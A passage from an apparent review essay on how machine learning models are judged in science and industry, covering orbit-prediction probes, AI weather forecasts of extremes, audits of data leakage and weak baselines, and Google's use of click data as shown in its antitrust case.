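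The obvious remedy is to feed in coordinates as ordinary numbers, but Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues traced the poor results to small errors, which grew because each predicted position became an input for the next prediction. Eventually the predicted planet fell into its sun or flew off into space. They fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so the network learned to predict well from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, ordinary coordinates gave better predictions than bins for every amount of training data they tried.

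The network still did not learn Newton's law. It received up to 100 past positions, and linear probes recovered the size, shape and orientation of the ellipse from its internal activations with an R² of about 0.998, compared with about 0.9 for force. The network had apparently learned to fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue the curve, as Kepler might have done.

Liu and colleagues then restricted the network to the last two positions. The results reversed, with an R² of about 0.999 for force and about 0.9 for the ellipse. A standard approximation from mechanics helps to explain why. Over a short time step,

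next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at constant speed. They leave out only the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. When a network's input is just two positions, training strongly favors calculating the acceleration over working out the ellipse.

But the network with the longer history predicted better. Liu and colleagues attribute this to noise, which affects a force calculated from two points more than an ellipse fitted to many. A developer who chose between the networks by accuracy would therefore have kept the one that fitted ellipses rather than the one that encoded force.

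The simulated planets did not pull on one another, so every orbit was an exact ellipse and the network could predict it by fitting a curve. No held-out test drawn from the same simulations could have shown that the network had not learned the law of force. Real planets do pull on one another, and an ellipse fitted to Uranus's past positions would not have led astronomers to Neptune, because they needed a law of force to infer its position from its effect on Uranus.

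The second network did not learn Newton's law entirely from the data, because restricting it to two positions built in an important fact about mechanics, that two positions are enough to predict the next. Liu and colleagues call this restriction a minimal assumption that nature follows simple local rules. They also gave every sun the same mass. If the masses had varied, as in the earlier experiment, two positions would not have determined the next one, because the same two positions could belong to a planet under a strong or a weak pull. A scientist studying an unfamiliar process would not know in advance how much history to allow, and relying on the predictive score would have led to the wrong choice here.

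The two papers also used different tests. Vafa and colleagues tested how a model behaves when fine-tuned on something new, while Liu and colleagues examined what they could read from its internal numbers. A quantity can be readable even if the model doesn't use it, which is one reason Vafa and colleagues gave for not relying on linear probes. Liu and colleagues did not run the inductive bias probe on their two-position network, so whether it would pass is unknown.

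Both tests also require the people running them to know the answer beforehand. Researchers can check for Newtonian force because they know Newton's law. A biologist could not use either method to learn which quantities to look for in a model of a poorly understood cell. Both groups acknowledge this limitation in some form.

### Cyclones missing from the training data

Weather forecasting offers a test with real data and models that forecasters use. Physics-based models solve equations for the motion of the atmosphere. AI models instead learn from decades of past weather, usually ERA5, a reconstruction of the global atmosphere that combines observations with a physics-based model. If an AI model has learned the physics of storms from moderate ones, it should be able to forecast a storm stronger than any in its training data.

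Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested this with FourCastNet, an AI model that takes relatively little compute to train. They removed from the training data every moment when air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Stronger cyclones have lower pressure at their centre, so this removed nearly all tropical cyclones of Category 3 and above, along with a quarter of the training data. For comparison, they trained other versions on the full data and on data with a quarter removed at random but the strong cyclones kept. They trained five copies on each dataset and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

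The versions trained on strong cyclones forecast the 20 storms fairly well, though they tended to underestimate their strength. The version trained without strong cyclones failed, and the smaller amount of data was not the cause, because a version with a random quarter of the training data missing did about as well as the full one. When the version that failed started from a weak storm, the predicted storm strengthened at first, but the strengthening slowed sharply near the 988 threshold. When it started from a storm stronger than any in its training data, the predicted storm weakened. It forecast Hurricane Lee in 2023 as a Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5, with no sign of the error.

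All of these versions had similar scores for global weather and for weaker cyclones, so a developer looking only at the usual scores would not have noticed the problem.

Sun and colleagues trained two more sets of models, one without strong cyclones from the western Pacific and one without those from the North Atlantic. These models forecast Category 5 storms in the missing region much better than the models that had seen no strong tropical cyclones at all, although not as well as the fully trained ones. The models could apply what they had learned about strong cyclones in one ocean to another, but not what they had learned from the deep storms of higher latitudes, which have equally low pressures but get their energy in a different way.

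*Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* examines a similar case, the 2024 rainfall in Dubai, which was unprecedented there. The AI model GraphCast forecast it well, perhaps because comparable events had happened elsewhere. This ability would be very useful to a forecaster, but it is closer to recognizing a familiar kind of storm in a new place than to deriving a new kind from physical law.

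Sun and colleagues also tested directly whether FourCastNet's storms follow a known physical relationship. In a real cyclone, above the lowest layer of air, the pressure difference that pushes air inward nearly balances the effects of the wind's circular motion and the Earth's rotation. The storms in ERA5 show this balance, but FourCastNet's storms did not within about 200 kilometres of the centre. The fully trained version forecast the storms' strength far better than the version trained without strong cyclones, but its storms were no more consistent with the balance.

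The experiment covers one model and one type of weather. Sun and colleagues speculate that the result also applies to other AI weather models because those models learn in much the same way.

### Record-breaking weather

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested existing models on unprecedented weather. For each month and each grid cell on land outside Antarctica, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the highest wind speed in the ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017. They then collected every case in 2020 that broke one of these records: 162,751 for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind. Many were neighbouring cells in the same heatwave or storm, so there were far fewer independent events.

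Zhang and colleagues compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Across all weather, the AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES did better at almost every forecast length. The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. The researchers concluded that the models behaved as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme values in their training data, similar to the way a random forest cannot predict values outside its training range.

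But an ideal forecast could produce the same pattern. The three AI models each give a single number, and a model trained to minimize squared error learns to give the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the record is 40 degrees and the best available information puts tomorrow's temperature around 39. The forecast that minimizes the expected squared error is 39. If the temperature reaches 41, that forecast is 2 degrees too low, and if it reaches 42, 3 degrees too low. Anyone who looks only at record-breaking days will find that the forecasts were too mild, and that the shortfall grew with the margin by which the record was broken. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues make this argument in general form in *Beyond the record* (2026). HRES calculates one possible course of the weather rather than an average, so it produces extremes more often, whether or not they occur.

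Selecting cases by their outcome can favour a model that forecasts too many extremes, so Zhang and colleagues also looked at false alarms and at cases in which both HRES and a version of GraphCast had forecast a record. HRES still did better. The comparison can also depend on which data are treated as the truth. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues judged the AI models against ERA5 but HRES against its own starting data, which is standard practice. Van Velthoven and colleagues judged two-day forecasts for 2020 from all the models against the same reference. All three AI models beat HRES on heat and cold records when the reference was ERA5, but HRES beat them when the reference was its own starting data. HRES did better on the intensity of record winds with either reference.

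Zhongwei Zhang, the first author of the record study, is also an author of a later re-examination. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, compared HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a newer AI model, Aurora, on the weather of 2022, using the same reference data for all four. For heat records, they found the following:

| Model | Share of records missed | Share of record forecasts that were false alarms | Records forecast for each one observed |
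|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES missed the fewest records but raised the most false alarms. It generally scored best when only the records that occurred were counted. When false alarms were also counted, HRES did considerably worse than the AI models at longer forecast lengths, and Aurora was generally best. However, this second score can penalize a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss, and a city preparing for a deadly heatwave might want misses penalized more heavily.

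Biegert and colleagues separated how informative the forecasts were from how well their values were adjusted, and found that the four models' forecasts contained similar information about extremes, though Pangu-Weather's contained somewhat less. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) reports that, after the same statistical adjustment of every model's forecasts, the AI models were the most informative about extremes in most settings, including at thresholds that correspond to records.

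### Forecasting a range of outcomes

Newer AI models avoid the problem with averages by producing an ensemble, a set of possible forecasts that gives a probability for each outcome. Forecasting centres have long produced ensembles by running physics-based models many times. Two studies from October 2026 compared the two kinds of ensemble on records set in 2022.

In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) found that 39 to 45 percent of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the European Centre's physics-based ensemble. For the AI model WeatherNext 2, the figure was 9 to 17 percent. A standard statistical correction fixed much of this problem, lowering the physics-based ensemble's figure to 9 to 16 percent. Even after the correction, the AI models did better on scores that count both misses and false alarms.

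Van Velthoven and colleagues found that all four AI ensembles they tested beat the physics-based one on heat and cold records when judged against ERA5. Two days ahead, the AI ensembles' error scores for record-breaking values were 18 to 34 percent lower for heat and 34 to 41 percent lower for cold. For heat, their advantage grew as the threshold was raised further above the old record, the opposite of what one would expect from a model whose forecasts had an upper limit. Results for wind were mixed, and one AI model was clearly worse.

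Some of this improvement came from avoiding false alarms, which are forecasts of records that never happened. This accounted for about 99 percent of WeatherNext 2's gain on heat records two days ahead. At the highest threshold, there were only 28 cases of record heat to test, and on those its forecasts were about 18 percent worse than the physics-based ones. Avoiding false alarms is part of forecasting, but it is weaker evidence that a model can predict an unprecedented heatwave. For cold extremes, the AI models also did better on the cases that did occur.

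The two studies also reached different conclusions about the physics-based ensemble's errors. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that it forecast far too many of the most extreme heat records, while Wessel and colleagues found that it forecast too few records. They used different reference data and thresholds, which probably explains most of the discrepancy.

More recent evidence on cyclones is also mixed. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, compared three AI ensembles with the European Centre's on 178 cyclones. The best AI ensemble, FGN, gave better probabilities for a storm's location than the European Centre's in about 90 percent of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could score, but the peak winds it forecast were still too weak. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* presents a model trained on a database of historical cyclones as well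 as general weather data. On storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of track, strength and size were on average as good as those that leading operational models made at least a day closer to the event. AI models can therefore avoid forecasting winds that are too weak.

The change from averages to ensembles gives some support to the 2021 paper's second claim, that the way people use models shapes the methods they develop. The earlier AI models forecast too few extremes at least partly because their developers had trained them to minimize average error, and changing the training goal changed this behaviour. But the goals here concern what makes a good weather forecast and need not be connected with profit.

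These results do not settle whether the newer models have learned the physics of extreme weather. Van Velthoven and colleagues point out that a local record may resemble weather from another part of the world in a model's training data, so the model could beat the physics-based ensemble on such records without much extrapolation. Removing strong storms from the training data is a cleaner test, but it requires training a new model from scratch each time. Training one copy of FourCastNet took about a week on four processors, and Sun and colleagues needed 25 copies. The 2026 studies tested models that others had already trained, all of which could have learned from the strongest storms in their training records.

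## Audits of published science that relied on predictive scores

Most scientists who publish a predictive model have no known law to check it against, unlike the researchers who trained models on orbits. Their readers often have little besides the score to judge the model by, so several groups have re-examined published papers to see whether the scores supported the claims.

### Data leakage

Data leakage occurs when information from the test data reaches a model during training. Take an invented study that predicts a gene mutation from images of tissue. It has two images from each of 100 patients, half of whom carry the mutation, and the researchers randomly assign 160 of the 200 images to training. For about 80 percent of the test images, the same patient's other image is in the training data. Suppose the model has learned nothing about mutations but can recognize a patient it has seen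 before. It gets those images right and guesses the rest, so its expected accuracy is

0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.90

On new patients its accuracy would be 0.5. Splitting the data by patient instead of by image would have revealed this.

In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) mention a real study of tissue images with the same flaw. They define leakage more broadly, to include any misleading link between inputs and answers that comes from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. One study predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients were taking drugs to treat it. Another left out borderline cases of autism, which are often the hardest to diagnose, so its test was easier than real diagnosis.

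Kapoor and Narayanan searched for reviews in which researchers had documented such errors in their own fields, and included only work that used a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim. They found 22 reviews from 17 fields, which identified 294 affected papers. The May 2024 list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* has 41 reviews from 30 fields, with 648 affected papers.

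These are counts of known cases and do not give an error rate. Kapoor and Narayanan call their figure a lower bound, partly because most reviewers read only the papers and not the code. But researchers probably tend to review fields where they already suspect problems, so the share of papers with errors may be higher in these reviews than in science generally. The share also varies widely between reviews. One in neuroimaging found errors in 18 of 122 papers, while one of legal research found them in 156 of 171. Those 156 papers make up almost a quarter of the total count.

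Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined research on predicting civil wars to see how much leakage can matter. Four papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex models, such as random forests, did much better than logistic regression. All four had leakage that nobody could have found just by reading the papers. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not do meaningfully better than logistic regression.

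The same two researchers describe a more prominent case in *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, a post in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. A 2020 cancer paper in *Nature* had more than 600 citations before anyone discovered its data leakage.

*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measured how much different kinds of leakage inflate scores across 2,047 benchmark datasets. Selection, such as choosing a model after seeing its test score, inflated scores the most, more than memorization, which was the problem in the invented study above.

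### Weak baselines

Even a score without leakage can mislead if researchers compare it with a poor alternative. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) looked for this problem in work on partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as a fluid's velocity change over space and time. Conventional programs often solve these equations on a grid, and a finer grid is more accurate but takes longer. Many papers report that a neural network can approximate the answer much faster.

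McGreivy and Hakim judged these comparisons by two rules. First, the two methods must be equally accurate or take equally long. A conventional program can run faster on a coarser grid, so without this rule a researcher could conclude that a program is many times faster than itself. Second, the conventional method must be an efficient one for the equation. When they were unsure whether a paper had followed a rule, they assumed that it had.

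The audit found 82 papers that compared the speed of machine learning with that of a conventional method on fluid-related equations, and 76 of them claimed that machine learning was faster. Sixty of those 76 (79 percent) broke at least one rule for fair comparison, two were doubtful and 14 compared the methods fairly. The fair comparisons tended to show smaller gains.

McGreivy and Hakim then reproduced results from ten papers, this time comparing machine learning with stronger conventional methods, which beat it in seven of them. In one case, machine learning's speed advantage fell from a thousandfold to sevenfold. In another, a model that had appeared a thousand times faster was ten times slower.

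They also looked for signs that researchers were leaving out negative results. In a random sample of papers on machine learning for these equations, 232 abstracts mentioned positive or negative results. Of these, 220 mentioned only positive ones, 12 mentioned both, and none mentioned only negative ones.

For a more direct measure, McGreivy and Hakim took a random sample of 60 papers that used physics-informed neural networks, a popular method known to be much slower than conventional programs at solving such equations. They assumed that the researchers knew about this weakness. Only five of the papers compared the method's speed or computing requirements with those of a conventional method in the abstract, and only seven did so anywhere. By contrast, of the 76 papers that claimed an advantage, 61 reported it in the abstract. McGreivy and Hakim concluded that researchers highlight the comparison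 when it favours them and usually omit it when it does not.

Part of this contrast comes from how McGreivy and Hakim chose the papers. They required a speed comparison for the group of 76 but not for the group of 60. Seven papers in the second group made the comparison, and five of those (71 percent) put it in the abstract, close to the first group's 80 percent. Still, 53 of the 60 papers did not mention a serious known drawback of their method. The researchers describe their findings on reporting bias as evidence rather than proof.

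### AI use and the range of topics

Other researchers have studied whether scientists' use of AI affects which subjects they work on. The best-known study is *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which *Nature* published in 2026. The researchers used 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences, taken from OpenAlex, an open research database. They left out computer science and mathematics to study scientists who use AI rather than those who develop it.

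The researchers trained a language model on titles and abstracts to find papers that used AI, with papers from AI journals and conferences as the positive examples. They then asked experts to label a sample of 1,320 papers. The model's F1 score, which accounts for both missed papers and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier, was 0.875. The model identified 310,957 AI papers, 0.75 percent of the total.

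Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year and received 4.84 times as many citations as those who did not. Junior scientists who used it became project leaders 1.37 years sooner.

To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used another language model to turn each paper into a list of 768 numbers, which act as coordinates. Papers on similar subjects have similar coordinates. They drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers from a field, found the average position of each group and calculated

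knowledge extent = distance from the average position to the farthest paper in the group

They repeated this 1,000 times for each field. The median knowledge extent was 4.63 percent smaller for AI papers, and smaller in all six sciences. Knowledge extent measures distance, so this does not mean that 4.63 percent of topics had disappeared. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22 percent less likely to cite one another than papers that cited the same non-AI paper.

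Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect. Scientists who take up AI may already have more money, better data or larger ambitions. The gaps in output and citations remained when the researchers compared scientists with similar early careers, but those scientists can still differ in other ways.

When tracing careers, Hao and colleagues classified scientists by whether they had ever published an AI paper, which also makes prolific scientists more likely to count as AI users. If AI had no effect on output and each paper had a 0.75 percent chance of using it, a scientist with 100 papers would have a 53 percent chance of counting as an AI user, compared with 7 percent for a scientist with ten. AI users would still look more productive.

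AI may not have caused the narrowing either. Hao and colleagues found that AI papers were concentrated in areas with plenty of data, while funding priorities made almost no difference. Scientists already working in those areas may have been the first to find AI useful.

A reader of the newsletter Programmable Mutter also objected that the classifier picks out papers that share technical terms such as "neural network", and that such papers will tend to have similar coordinates whatever they are about. *When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) used a different measure on 227 million works. In most fields, the five most common topics made up a share of AI-based papers about 20 percentage points higher than their share of other papers. This makes it less likely that the narrowing depends on one way of measuring distance. But OpenAlex assigns these topics partly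 from the words in a paper, so the objection still partly applies.

Other work from 2026 is more mixed. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) found that AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth for creativity, measured by combining novelty with citations. Research could still be narrowing, since papers can combine ideas in unusual ways while concentrating on the same subjects. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that language models first widened the range of medical research and later narrowed it.

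AlphaFold offers better evidence about cause and effect because researchers gained access to hundreds of thousands of its predicted protein structures almost overnight in July 2021. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) compares proteins that had no known structure before then with proteins that did. Basic research on the first group rose by 15 to 40 percent relative to the second, but early-stage drug development showed no such shift. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) uses the same release to test the worry that AI narrows research, and also finds that AI can redirect scientists' attention.

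These results may fit those of Hao and colleagues. If scientists use AI where data are plentiful, an ordinary AI tool will draw them towards well-studied subjects, but a model that supplies data about neglected proteins can lead them to study those proteins.

### A borrowed standard or older incentives

One explanation for the errors in published papers is that scientists borrowed the wrong standard from machine learning. Hogg and Villar argued that machine learning researchers judge a model mainly by its score on held-out data. Scientists may have started to treat a good score as proof of a claim about the world.

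Much of the evidence on leakage doesn't fit this explanation well. In 14 of the 41 reviews on the Princeton list, some papers had no separate test data. Following machine learning's most basic rule would have improved those papers. The borrowed standard is a better explanation when researchers held out the test data properly but took them from the wrong source. Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of models that detected pneumonia in images from one hospital but did poorly on images from another.

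Scientists also used predictive scores without the safeguards that often go with them. In a modelling contest, an independent organizer keeps the test data away from the competitors. A company can release a model to a small number of users and see whether it works. A scientist usually has all the data while building the model, and can publish before anyone tries it on new cases. In the 2021 paper by Pion-Tonachini and colleagues, both loops include a later check, from users in one and from a new experiment in the other, but a model in a paper that ends with a held-out score has had neither check.

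McGreivy and Hakim largely favour the other explanation, that scientists were making these mistakes long before they took up machine learning. Researchers make many choices about what to test and report, often after seeing the results, and journals prefer positive findings. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) cites an earlier audit of physiology and pharmacology papers that found extensive statistical errors in 2007–2010 and little improvement by 2012–2015, before AI use took off in those areas. Tim Requarth, a neuroscientist and journalist, similarly argues in *AI won't fix a broken system* that AI can speed up research without removing the obstacles that were already slowing science.

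Retractions provide some indirect evidence. Castro-Torres and colleagues found that AI-based papers had higher retraction rates than others in nearly every health field. In dentistry, for example, the rate was 0.92 per 1,000 for AI-based papers and 0.44 for others. But AI-based papers had the highest rate in only four of 17 fields in the physical sciences and engineering, where researchers develop AI methods as well as use them. Inexperience therefore seems a more likely main cause than machine learning's own standard, which one might expect to do the most harm in those fields. However, retraction rates also depend on how carefully a field checks its papers.

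Older incentives and inexperience therefore seem to explain more of these errors than the borrowed standard does. Industry may still have contributed. McGreivy and Hakim mention that well-paid jobs in industry depend on the belief that machine learning is useful for science, and according to the Princeton page, hype about commercial AI may spread to research. Neither source measures how much this affected the papers.

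### Errors outside the published record

A paper's claim may still be true when an audit shows that its evidence is too weak. A paper can also pass an audit and be wrong. For example, the two biases that Hogg and Villar describe, from averaging many predictions and from relying on emulators, can occur even when the test data are clean and the baseline is strong.

These audits also cannot show that scientists make such errors more often than companies do, because companies do not publish most of their models and the Princeton list deliberately excludes work on products. Kapoor and Narayanan mention that leakage exaggerated the performance of models for predicting child maltreatment, so models meant for practical use can have this problem too.

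For *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception*, Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten engineers at a car manufacturer who worked on systems that detect objects on the road or monitor the driver. All six who prepared data or built and tested models had encountered leakage, at work or in academic and personal projects. One had pooled images from different vehicles and split them at random, much as in the invented study of tissue images. Another had allowed leakage on purpose because a pilot study had too little data, and the company never released that model.

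Those who had encountered leakage in industry said their teams caught it during feasibility or pilot work, long before a product reached customers. This supports the idea that product development provides a later check. But three of the five researchers worked for Volvo Cars. Ten people at one company also cannot show how common such errors are, and engineers can report only the leaks that somebody noticed.

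## Records from deployed products

Companies rarely publish how they train their models on customer data, but an antitrust suit forced Google to reveal a good deal about its search engine. The US Justice Department and eleven states sued the company in October 2020. In 2024 a federal court ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly through contracts that made it the default search engine on most phones and browsers. A year later the court had to decide whether Google should share its data with rivals, so it needed to know how useful the data were. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) draws on internal documents and sworn testimony about what data Google collects, which models it trains on them and how much they help.

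### Clicks as training data

For each search, Google logs the words of the query, the user's language, location and type of device, and the results it showed. It also logs which links the user clicked, how long they hovered over a link, and whether and how quickly they came back from a page. In one internal document, Google called every such interaction "another bit of training data".

Navboost, one of Google's core ranking systems, adds up the clicks that each result received for each query. A witness described it as "just a giant table". For the query "jaguar", the table might show that 70 percent of users chose the car maker's site and 20 percent chose a page about the animal. Google can use those figures to rank the pages without explaining what a jaguar is or why people search for one.

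Google's Navboost uses 13 months of clicks and queries from users worldwide. Bing, Google's largest rival, would need more than 17 years to collect as many. Google keeps refreshing the data behind its ranking systems because old clicks can mislead. For example, someone who searches for "us open" probably wants golf in June but tennis in September. Google also uses search data to decide which websites to visit, how often to revisit them and which new features to keep.

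The District Court found that Google's product-data loop also runs through advertising, which makes it longer than the one Pion-Tonachini and colleagues drew. Better results attract users, users attract advertisers, and advertising revenue pays for the contracts that bring in more users. About half of all US searches reached Google through the contracts at issue. So a company can gather more data because its product is better, or because it has paid to be the first product people see.

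The court declined Google's request to calculate what share of the company's data resulted from illegal conduct, saying that no precedent required such precision. The record is good evidence that the loop exists, but it can't be used to measure how fast the loop would run without the contracts.

### Rare searches

A table of past clicks is no help with a query that nobody has typed before, and little help with one that only a few people have typed. According to a Google document, queries that Google sees rarely or only once make up about a third of all searches and 90 percent of all distinct queries. An OpenAI executive estimated that a bit more than half of what ChatGPT's users want depends on such uncommon queries.

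Google's advantage is largest here. An expert witness examined 3.7 million distinct phrases that people had typed into Google or Bing during one week. People had typed 93 percent of them only into Google, 4.8 percent only into Bing, and about 2 percent into both.

For example, suppose two pages could answer a query, and 60 percent of users would prefer the first. A search engine shows both pages side by side, counts the clicks, and from then on puts the more popular page on top. If nine people have made the search, there is about a 27 percent chance that four or fewer clicked the better page, in which case the engine will choose the wrong one. With 81 searches, the chance of choosing the wrong page falls to about 3 percent, and with 729 it is less than one in a million.

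Both large and small search engines have enough clicks on common queries that more would barely improve their results. More data helps with rare queries, where having nine times as many clicks can determine whether an engine has enough evidence to rank results reliably. Americans made nine times as many searches on Google as on all its rivals combined, and nineteen times as many on mobile devices. Returns to data can diminish steeply for each query but remain substantial for the search engine as a whole, because people keep typing new queries.

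Google also dealt with rare queries by building a model that needed less data about each one. This model, RankEmbed, is a neural network that can match a query to a page with a similar meaning even if some of the words differ. If many people have searched for "how to stop a tap dripping", RankEmbed may use what it learned from those searches when somebody types "leaky faucet repair", whereas a table treats the two queries as unrelated. Google trained it on scores from paid human raters and a portion of 70 days of search logs. It gave better results than Google's earlier ranking models with a hundredth of the data. Google's vice president of search testified that a later version particularly helped with rare queries.

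This is some evidence for the 2021 paper's claim that the use of a model shapes the method. A search engine has to answer queries it has never seen, which favoured a model that generalizes from similar queries over one that memorizes. But the need to learn from few examples isn't specific to industry, since a biologist with 23 recipes has it too.

### The value of more data

The Google case does not prove that whoever has the most data has the best product, but the evidence supports a weaker version of that claim.

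The District Court did find that user data directly improve search results. It credited a 2021 Apple study in which Google's results were more relevant than Bing's in almost every comparison, especially for rare queries. But the companies behind the two search engines differ in many ways besides their data. The head of DuckDuckGo, a smaller search engine, testified that access to Google's data could speed up his company's work by years. He was well placed to know, but his company also stood to receive the data.

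A better estimate comes from an economic analysis that the ruling calls the Allcott study. It used records of Bing searches from 2021 and 2022, in which more than 38.7 percent of queries were ones that people had made fewer than 100 times in a year. The economists estimated that if Bing could learn from Google's data as well as its own, the share of results pages on which users clicked something would rise from 23.5 to 24.8 percent, a relative gain of about 5.5 percent from a very large increase in data. In a calculation they described as more speculative, they estimated that Bing's market share would change by only about one percent, since users respond weakly to a modest improvement in quality.

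The court pointed out that the study covered only searches on desktop computers, where Bing is often the default and its quality is already comparable to Google's. On mobile devices, Bing handled 1.3 percent of queries and Google 94.9 percent, so the same data might help Bing more there. Clicks are also an imperfect measure of quality, because a user who finds the answer at the top of the results page has no reason to click.

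The court found that returns from more data diminish, but that the point at which more data stop being worth much is "far from established" and that data keep some value even beyond it. An expert witness expected small search engines to improve at an increasing rate as they gained data, before the gains tailed off. On that view, extra data are worth most to companies that have some but not a great deal.

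Click data also seem to be much less useful for some models than for others. Google considered using them in the initial training of Gemini, its general-purpose language model, but decided that the benefit did not justify the cost. Witnesses from Microsoft and OpenAI testified that their companies did not train base models on clicks either. Google did use some search data later in training, to fine-tune a model that writes the summaries above its search results. But the court saw no evidence that this made Google's AI products better than their competitors, and declined to order Google to share those data. As of 2025, Google had by far the largest record of what people search for but no clear lead in chatbots.

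### Sharing the clicks

As a remedy, the District Court ordered Google to give qualified competitors the click data behind Navboost and RankEmbed, but not the models themselves. It required at least two deliveries because the data go out of date, but intended to cap the number so that rivals would still have to build something of their own. Google's economist had warned that rivals would otherwise rely on Google's work, and that Google would have less reason to improve a product whose benefits it had to share. An economist for the government replied that stronger rivals would give Google more reason to improve.

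The EU went further in July 2026. Southern (2026) reported in *Google Must Share Anonymized Search Data With Rivals* that the EU's rules cover both rival search engines and AI chatbots that can search the web. They will receive records daily for five years at prices based on cost, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*. Daily data lets rivals keep up with the news, which they couldn't do if they received data only a few times over several years.

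Privacy makes the most useful data the hardest to share. If somebody in a small town searches for a rare disease, the query may identify that person even with the name removed, but it is also the sort of query missing from a small search engine's records. A common safeguard is to release only queries that enough different people have made, which removes the rare ones. Google's own privacy filters removed 99 percent of queries from data it released under an earlier European rule. An expert for the government told the US court that Google could combine several techniques to protect users and still keep the data useful, but nobody could say in advance how useful the data would be.

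Google has appealed against the EU order and warned of irreversible harm, according to Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026). The American case is also under appeal, and Google argues that it competed on its merits, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The government wants the appeals court to stop Google sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports. Both sides asked for a hearing as early as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. A reversal could change what Google must share, but not its engineers' testimony about how the models work.

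### Predicting a click that somebody pays for

Google sells most of its search advertisements by the click, so it earns nothing from an advertisement that users ignore. To choose an advertisement, it therefore needs a reasonably accurate estimate of the probability that the user will click, whereas ranking web pages only requires putting them in the right order.

Take a much simplified auction with two advertisers. One offers $2 per click and the other offers $1. If 1 percent of users would click the first advertisement and 3 percent would click the second, then the expected revenue each time is

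first: 0.01 × $2 = 2 cents

second: 0.03 × $1 = 3 cents

The search engine should show the second advertisement. But if its model puts that advertisement's click rate at 1.5 percent, the expected revenue appears to be only 1.5 cents, so the engine shows the first one instead and loses a cent each time. Over a billion showings, the loss comes to $10 million, which would pay for a good deal of work on small improvements in the model's accuracy.

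Google can also learn what happened after the click. According to the District Court, advertisers send Google records of purchases, time spent on their websites and visits to shops, which Google joins to the clicks to judge whether an advertisement had any value. A model trained on these records can predict which users are likely to buy. Advertisers would surely like to know whether the advertisement persuaded those users or they would have bought the product anyway, but the prediction can be made without knowing this.

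The same records show that a company's aims can differ greatly from improving its predictions. Google could adjust its auctions with what the court calls "pricing knobs", and it often raised prices by 5 to 15 percent at a time so that advertisers would mistake the increases for ordinary fluctuations. Its surveys suggested that advertisers noticed prices rising but did not blame Google. The court found that Google also used these adjustments to meet revenue targets. Advertising revenue rose from nearly $47 billion in 2014 to more than $146 billion in 2021, though much of that growth came from people making more searches.

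This is unusually direct support for the first claim in the 2021 paper, at least for Google. The company wanted accurate predictions because they earned money, and when it could earn more by changing the price instead of the prediction, it changed the price.

### A coding assistant that learns within hours

Cursor is a code editor with AI built in. Its Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer can accept the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes how the company trains Tab's model on which suggestions users accept and reject. The model runs whenever a user types a character or moves the cursor, and it handles more than 400 million requests a day.

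Unwanted suggestions distract users, so the model sometimes has to show nothing. Even a perfect model couldn't always predict what a programmer was about to do. In 2022, GitHub Copilot, a competing product, added a small separate model to filter suggestions. The filter scored each possible suggestion using 11 inputs, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid any that scored below 15 percent.

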